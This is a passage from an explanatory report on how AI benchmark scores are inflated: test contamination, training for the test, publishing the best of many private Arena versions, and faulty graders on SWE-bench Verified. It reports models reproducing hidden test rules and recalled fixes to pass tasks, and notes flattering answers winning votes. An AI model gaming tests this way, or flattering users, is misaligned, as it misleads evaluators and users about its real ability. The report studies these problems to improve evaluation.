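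If ERNIE had answered its leaked questions only as well as the other questions on each benchmark, its average would have dropped by about one point and it would still have come first. This estimate is probably too generous to the model, which may also have trained on questions it didn't recite. The true inflation is between one point and 16.6, and the change in ranking depends on the zero-credit rule.

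The recitation test can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems but stores different solutions for many of them. ERNIE recited 98.8% of HumanEval+'s questions, but only 6.1% together with the stored solution, so the strict rule, which requires both, counted few of them as leaked. A model that recites nothing may still have trained on the benchmark, especially on reworded or translated copies.

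An agent's output can also reveal exposure to a benchmark's tests. Terminal-Bench hides the tests that check an agent's work. In early November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those tests in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still applied the original rule.

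*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. In a task to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the tests allowed for each of the four voices, although the instructions gave no ranges. Choirs have conventional ranges, so a single case like this could be an informed guess. The difference between the two models, and the use of a rule that the task contradicted, are harder to explain as guesses.

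### Writing a matching test

Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores, as the ImageNet researchers did, if they can make the new questions as hard as the old ones.

The best-known attempt for language models is GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Scale AI paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Reviewers checked the problems, and other workers solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection that kept the answers similar in numerical size to GSM8K's.

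The researchers used three tests to check how closely the new problems matched GSM8K's. Workers who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. The new problems were, if anything, slightly easier, so difficulty was unlikely to explain a model's lower score on them.

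The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The pattern differed by family:

- Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points.
- The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly.
- Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

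Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for its largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. Even the overfitted models could reason to some extent, since Phi-2 solved over half of the new problems.

Contamination explained only part of the gap. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned GSM8K's questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained to reason step by step, assigned them a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their published training data but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some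 developers trained on similar problems, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. The method also can't detect preparation that helps equally with old and new questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by the same amount on the half it hadn't seen. Accuracy would probably have been just as high on newly written MuSR puzzles, so the method would have found no gap.

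The researchers got a smaller gain with a more realistic amount of contamination. An earlier version of the paper, *soft contamination*, describes a training set of 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each of 125 puzzles. Scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. But the researchers took that contamination rate from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common on the web, and they found no natural copies of MuSR in Olmo's data. The result therefore shows what this much contamination could do, but it isn't evidence that MuSR scores have been affected.

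### Rewording old questions, and using recent ones

Rewriting existing questions to check for memorisation takes less work than writing a new test. If a model solves a problem about a baker but fails when the problem is changed so that the baker sells 40 rolls, it probably memorised the original answer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how reliable this check is.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer barely affected the scores, while about 100 produced a sudden jump. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers, so a reworded test would have revealed all of the inflation. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect, so a few copies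 in a huge training set may barely raise scores.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found that training models on the facts needed for test tasks raised their accuracy even after the tasks were reworded. Each of the 2,048 tasks had four possible answers, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one version had been trained on the fact and the other hadn't. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the structure of the task.

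The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a long solution, which the question's exact wording seems to have triggered. Singh's much larger models only had to link a code in the question to one of four answers, and the code was still there after rewording. Rewording a question can therefore reveal memorized text but miss a memorized fact about the answer.

Rewriting can also make a question harder. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models seem to have had an advantage on the familiar tasks, but some of the drop may come from harder requirements. Checks with human solvers, like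 GSM1k's, would have helped separate the two effects.

A date cut-off limits a test to questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their dates, so a tester can score only the recent ones. But a contest may reuse an old problem under a new story, recent problems may be harder than old ones, and developers don't always disclose when their last round of training ended. The problems also stop being new once the next model trains on them.

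Different checks can give different results for the same model. *ConStat* (2024) estimates how far a model's score exceeds what its results on a comparison set would predict. For Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science quiz, the estimated excess was 4.0 points against reworded questions, 7.6 points against new ones, and 0.4 points against a different benchmark of the same ability, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, audited six older models by three methods and concluded that no single method is enough. Developers who run such checks may still publish the scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about possible memorisation to their SWE-bench results.

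### Practising the type of task

None of these checks measures training for the test, because it needs no test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to estimate its effect. They compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the first stage of training, or choosing training data by their effect on benchmark scores. The researchers therefore split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

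accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

r is the score from guessing, C is the compute used in training, and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. The slope α is how fast accuracy rises with log C above that level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

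Then they gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

They also recreated the gap. When they gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When all the older models then got the same training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

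Another experiment makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the MMLU gap. Testers normally score ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer the model finds the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same, so memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Removing the listed options from MMLU shrank the newer models' lead there to 0.8 points. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice exams without necessarily knowing more.

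Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would give every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores, rather than ban this kind of preparation. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of forbidding it. When the models had all received the same training, the Qwen 1.5 models no longer looked better than Llama 2 or Pythia for the computing they had used, and the apparent progress since November 2023 was about a sixth as large.

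Models trained with more compute still scored higher after the extra training, so it doesn't make all models equal. But a tester needs enough suitable training material and permission to train each model, which developers of closed models may not give. Such material is much harder to make for long agent tasks than for multiple-choice questions. The adjusted score also reflects what a model could do after the extra training, while customers use the model as the developer ships it.

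### When practice counts as learning

Practising for the test is easiest to defend for GSM8K, because a model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned something useful, as a person would. Giving all the models equal preparation removes the newer models' lead, but it can't show whether their earlier practice taught them arithmetic or just the style of the test. The researchers answered this question for MMLU by changing the format, but they did no similar experiment on GSM8K.

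*soft contamination* raises a broader version of the defence. Developers may want to train a model on every common task, since a model that has practised everything its users ask for doesn't need to cope with unfamiliar work. The paper accepts this aim as legitimate but says developers should state it openly, because readers often take a high score to mean that a model can handle new kinds of problem.

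Showing that practice transfers takes more than a higher score on new questions from the same benchmark. The gain should also appear when the tester changes the format, and on a separate test of the same ability that the developer didn't prepare for. Training a second copy of the model for just as long on unrelated material would show how much of the gain comes from extra training of any kind.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran part of this test. After training on reworded MuSR puzzles, Olmo 3 did no better on TrueDetective, a set of detective mysteries. This is only weak evidence that the training failed to transfer, because the model scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. The mysteries may have been too hard for it to show any improvement.

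The results for programming were more encouraging. The earlier version of the paper reports that training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, while training on exact copies lowered it to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that the reworded problems were varied enough to force some real learning. But HumanEval also consists of short Python tasks, so the improvement carried over only to a similar kind of problem. A harder test for the model that practised on word problems would be a real bakery's accounts, with sales spread over several pages and some irrelevant figures.

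## Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, without training for the test or adapting to earlier results. The best score probably owes more to luck than the others do, and the resulting upward error is called **selection bias**.

### How much of the best score is luck

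Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions on a preference leaderboard, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest rating will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or about 20 points, above the true value. The expected overstatement is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten, and 22 with 50, so the first few extra entries provide most of the benefit.

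*The Leaderboard Illusion* derives the standard error for evenly matched models as about 347/√n points after n votes. The standard error is about 10 points with 1,200 votes per version, and four times as many votes would halve it.

Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best score often finds a better model. Let σ be the standard error of each rating, and let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings. If both follow normal distributions, the best of 27 will on average score 2.0 × √(τ² + σ²) points above the average version. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

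| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Lead of the best score over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the versions differ more, the best score is higher but less of it is due to luck, because the winner is more likely to be the best version. The rest of the score reflects only what voters would continue to prefer, which may not be a more useful model.

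New votes reduce the error. If the best of the 27 equal versions collects another 1,200 votes after the developer chooses it, its rating from old and new votes together will be about 10 points too high instead of 20. Using only the new votes would remove the error.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated how developers used private testing on Arena. The researchers combined records of about two million contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few contests.

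Arena's published data left out private entries, so the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models in each one who they were. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions shouldn't have affected the ratings. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate, because models sometimes misstate their origin and 14 private entries never revealed theirs.

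The researchers couldn't see the scores of other developers' private versions, so they entered some of Cohere's. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With margins that wide, publishing the better of two identical copies would overstate the rating by about six points on average.

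They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point difference is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, although luck may have exaggerated its lead.

In a simulation of versions with different true ratings, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points from ten versions. The size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and much of it may come from picking a version that is really better.

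The paper's appendix treats the whole gain as bias. In its example, 50 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. It puts the bias at about 56 points and concludes that even unlimited votes would not remove it. But its formula overestimates the gain for 50 versions. The expected gain is about 47 points, of which about 43 are real and four are luck. Unlimited votes would remove the luck, and the winner would still be a model that voters prefer. The real part of the gain isn't an error in the winner's rating, though it is still unfair if only some developers know they can choose among many versions.

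### Unequal access to votes

Private entries also give a developer data. When Arena sends a question to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep the question. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the contests the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. These daily peaks are rough because they come from only 100 to 152 contests a day, but sampling error can't explain a tenfold difference.

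Old questions are useful for preparing a model because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The figure rises to 9% with close matches included.

The researchers tested how much such data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of its training data came from Arena contests. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

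The paper's widely quoted 112% gain is the relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, in how often another model preferred the answers. It doesn't mean that the trained copy became twice as capable or that its Arena rating doubled. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data improved answers to Arena's type of question but not exam scores, as one would expect from training for the test.

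### Models that leave the contests

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in few or no contests between early March and late April 2025. These included about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model's rating can become misleading if visitors start asking different questions. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired before this change would keep a rating based mostly on English. Its old results would also affect the ratings of the models it was compared with, because the Bradley-Terry calculation links all the comparisons.

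In a simulation with four models and 2,000 contests, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order. But they had given the models extreme strengths and weaknesses. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type of task and only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

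### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the paper's claims, and it was right that private testing couldn't be shown to add 100 points through luck. In its note *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the original simulation only drew random numbers from a normal distribution and didn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The current version of the paper uses that model. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the normal approximation gives about 14 points for identical versions.

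Arena also argued that this error soon disappears as new votes arrive. The average model on its November 2026 text leaderboard had taken part in about 43,000 votes, enough that luck in the first few thousand would have very little effect on its score. But developers announce their rank at launch, when luck still affects the score almost as much as it did at first.

Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, and complained that the paper had left them out. The current version includes them. Arena is right that the copies' scores don't differ by more than chance, but a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing the copy that scores higher.

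Arena was also right that the 112% gain doesn't measure success with Arena's voters. It was measured on ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a model trained on Arena data might do better with the automated judge than with people.

Arena also objected that the paper's figure for the share of data going to open models, 8.8%, left out open-weight models such as Llama. Arena put the share at 40.9%. The current paper reports open-weight models separately from other open models, and their combined share is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. This total doesn't change the large shares that went to Google and OpenAI.

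The dispute over special treatment is harder to settle. Arena said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It had also published rules in March 2024 on testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which supports the complaint that the earlier rules were unclear. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, which may not have known about the option or may have had no use for it.

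Arena had first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the best score. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions tested and their scores. Arena defended the practice itself, telling The Decoder that if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing".

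### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, and the model appeared in second place on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed its score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Willison overlooked that description when writing *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. It said in a statement, reprinted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to change its rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. *The Verge Today's Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks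 gaming* quotes both statements.

Arena then tested the downloadable version. By 11 April it was in 32nd place, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Techedt's article *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked higher on an index of benchmark results, placing 15th of 101 models at release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

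Meta released a different model under the same name as the experimental version, so voters were judging two different models, and selection bias is a poor explanation for the fall from second to 32nd. The experimental version's popularity also seems to have been real. LMArena's sample table, which includes models from as late as the end of May 2025, lists it at 1,067 points, with a margin of about eight, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

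### What voters reward

The published contests give some idea of why voters liked the experimental version. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that it consistently wrote longer answers, used more formatting and often included emoticons. Willison had also noticed that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tended to do well on Arena.

A voter can judge the look of an answer in seconds, but checking its facts may take several minutes. Surge AI, a company that sells human-checked data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, and its staff's disagreement doesn't prove that the voters were wrong. But in one example, voters preferred a well-presented answer that invented a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

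The evidence that voters reward agreeableness is weaker. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter listed praising the user first in a mock recipe for winning on Arena, but that is an impression rather than a measurement. Praise can appeal to users outside Arena, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Arena tries to separate style from substance with what it calls style control. Arena adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation. With one feature, such as length, the formula becomes:

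chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A − w × d) / 400))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w is the number of rating points each unit of extra length is worth. The computer estimates w and the ratings together from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes answers twice as long, and the extra length is worth 30 points. The longer answers will win about 54% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put the model with longer answers 30 points ahead, while a style-controlled ranking would rate them equally.

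Because each model has its own rating, the calculation can estimate the effect of length only from contests in which a model's answers are longer or shorter than usual. It then applies the same estimate to every model, which can be unfair if one model pads its answers while another includes a warning that the user needs. The calculation can also adjust only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Words and bullet points are easy to count, but charm, false confidence and flattery are much harder to measure, so a developer could still gain votes through those.

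### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute, but it still lets developers choose among private versions. *Arena's Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, allows developers to test several unreleased versions "subject to our system's constraints" and states no maximum. Each version stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena gives the developer the results privately and shares conversation data to help improve the model.

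After a public release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. LMArena's 2025 rules applied this label only when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and they required 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model that was tested anonymously beforehand, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the old votes still count. If they do, a substantial error may remain after 2,000 new votes. For the best of 27 equally strong versions with 3,000 votes each, those new votes would reduce the expected error only from about 13 points to 8.

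The rules also cover what happened with Llama 4. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the score if the models differ or the official release doesn't follow within two weeks. The April 2026 version of *Arena's Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The October version no longer mentions this option.

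*The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena go further by permanently publishing every private score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena has done neither. It has published a list of retired models, as the paper requested, and it says it weights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings. But weighting can't show how a retired model would have answered newer kinds of question. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep private testing attractive to them.

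### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many hidden versions would make a published lead unconvincing.

The correction for choosing the best version depends on how closely the versions' scores move together. Related versions share much of the chance error in their scores on a fixed benchmark, as the ImageNet models did. In Yang and Chen's examples, choosing the best of 27 related versions required the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

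This protection is easy to overestimate. In one family of small models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation between versions was 0.90 across all the questions in two benchmarks. But the correlation between the versions' leaderboard scores was only 0.46, because the score gave the two benchmarks equal weight and most of the luck came from the smaller one.

Arena has almost no such protection, because different visitors judge each version on different questions. Yang and Chen analyzed 135,632 public votes and found correlations close to zero between models from the same developer. A developer that submits 27 versions to Arena therefore gets nearly 27 separate chances at a lucky score.

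Most of the leads between neighbouring models near the top of this Arena sample were too small to establish an advantage, even without correcting for hidden versions. Two leads were statistically significant on an ordinary test. First place's lead over second would not remain significant after a correction for 27 hidden versions, but a lead lower down would.

They found the same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on several benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 failed the ordinary test even before any correction for hidden versions. In one of their scenarios, the top model's lead was convincing if its developer had tried five versions but not if it had tried 20.

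Other choices in an evaluation can increase the gain from publishing only the best version. Yang and Chen cite Solomon Messing's estimate that a developer could gain 56 rating points by choosing among 27 versions when the tester doesn't average over different judges, prompts and random settings, but only 32 points under a better design. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently biased upward when testers tuned a model's setup and reported the winning setup's score.

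### Luck at the top without hidden versions

Selection bias appears even if every developer submits only one model and publishes its score. When a leaderboard has many models, the one in first place was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this bias on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs on which 173 models had scores.

Two models shared first place with 79.2%, and a resampling estimate suggests their scores were about 0.9 points too high. Each round of resampling drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models on those tasks, and compared the winner's score on them with its score on the full set. The estimate is the average difference over 5,000 rounds, adjusted for the smaller number of tasks.

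Most new records add less than that. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Some of these small rises may have been real, and a series of them can add up to clear progress, but each is weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. Xu and colleagues could not statistically separate the top 13 models.

Researchers estimated that the leader's score on each of 14 benchmarks was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the error exceeding one point on seven. To check their method, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction accounts only for competition among the models on the leaderboard, so chance could inflate the winner's score further if its developer privately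 tested other versions and never submitted them.

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be lucky on questions nobody has seen. Using more questions helps, but Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about four times as many. A larger test also can't correct a grader that rejects good answers.

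## Tests that mark answers wrongly

A grader can reject a correct answer because the stored answer is wrong, or because the grader checks for something the task description left out. It can also pass a bad answer. These faults matter more as models improve, because the models fail fewer of the sound tasks and faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 repair tasks have faulty tests, which reject any correct fix that lacks some unstated detail, such as a particular name for a new function. A model that relies on skill alone fails all 50 tasks.

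| Sound tasks the model can fix | Score | Tasks still to win | Share of these that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 275 | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 140 | 36% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 95 | 53% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 59 | 85% |

At 50%, the developer gains most by making the model better at repairs, but at 98%, better repairs can add at most nine passes, while learning the unstated details could add 50. Even a developer who doesn't know which tasks are faulty will push the model towards learning those details by keeping whatever changes raise the score.

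Faulty tasks can make the ranking wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 450 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones. Model A fixes 98% of the sound tasks and passes none of the faulty ones, for 441 passes. Model B fixes 94% of the sound tasks, but its training data included the original solutions to 30 faulty ones, so it gets 453 passes. Model B leads by 90.6% to 88.2%, although model A is better at repairs.

Model B has overfitted in the strict sense. Grading faults that recur from question to question create a gap in validity instead. If a grader accepts "$7" but not "$7.00", a model that learns to leave out the cents will keep its advantage on new questions marked the same way.

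### Old benchmarks near their ceiling

Faulty questions can account for most of a strong model's errors on a benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed badly written questions. One question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer was 2.

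On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the questions or stored answers. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the leading models' error rates. These counts are minimums because the check misses any faulty question on which all the models matched the stored answer.

But some of the failures were real and surprisingly basic. One question described stirring coffee with a pen as a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When Vendrow and colleagues asked for the second of two events, several models gave the first more than 85% of the time.

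These models date from January 2025, and newer ones may no longer make the same mistakes. Developers could still miss similar ones, though, because they tend to retire a benchmark once scores level off at 90 to 95%. They assume the remaining errors are the benchmark's fault, so they have little reason to check whether the model is failing at something simple.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench, first released in 2023, has the best-documented grading faults of any coding benchmark. Its makers built each task from a problem that had been reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. They took the original report, the code as it stood before the fix, and the tests that came with the fix.

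The model gets the report and the old code but doesn't see the tests. Its repair must pass two sets of tests. Those in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Those in the second pass both before and after the original fix, so they catch repairs that break something else.

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion, not to define every acceptable solution. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example in which a user of the scikit-learn library reported that it ignored an option called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the repaired code displays a warning that the option is going away, in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, so an agent would almost never pass.

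### The Verified set

In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers tried to remove such tasks. They hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the report was too vague and on whether the tests might reject valid repairs. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to exclude a task.

This strict rule excluded 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many tasks in both groups. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. It also published the developers' instructions and their labels for every task.

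With the best open scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Part of the increase came from the new set's easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faults had made the model look worse than it was. If the two scores are comparable, GPT-4o must have passed roughly 8% of the excluded tasks to reach 16% overall, so the faults didn't make all of those tasks impossible.

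Epoch AI, a research group, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were still flawed. It reasoned that the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix and that three people had checked each task. But maintainers accept a fix because it solves their problem, and its tests may still reject a different solution that also works.

### The retirement of Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

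The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that were too narrow. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, was to add Python's type hints to diagrams. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails before the tests run.

Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for work that wasn't in the description. One fix to sympy, a mathematics library, solved three problems at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. The other 5.1% had various faults.

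The audit covered the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks it found, about 82, mean that at least about 16% of all 500 are faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate. Because the audit started from failures, it was better suited to finding tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones.

If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, depended on an unstated setting called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting while working on the task. OpenAI also got models from three developers, including itself, to reproduce details of the original tasks or fixes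 from memory.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory. OpenAI went further and concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming ability. It didn't publish scores that excluded the faulty or leaked tasks, which would have tested this directly. Still, the audit is good evidence that small gains near the top had become very hard to interpret.

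OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

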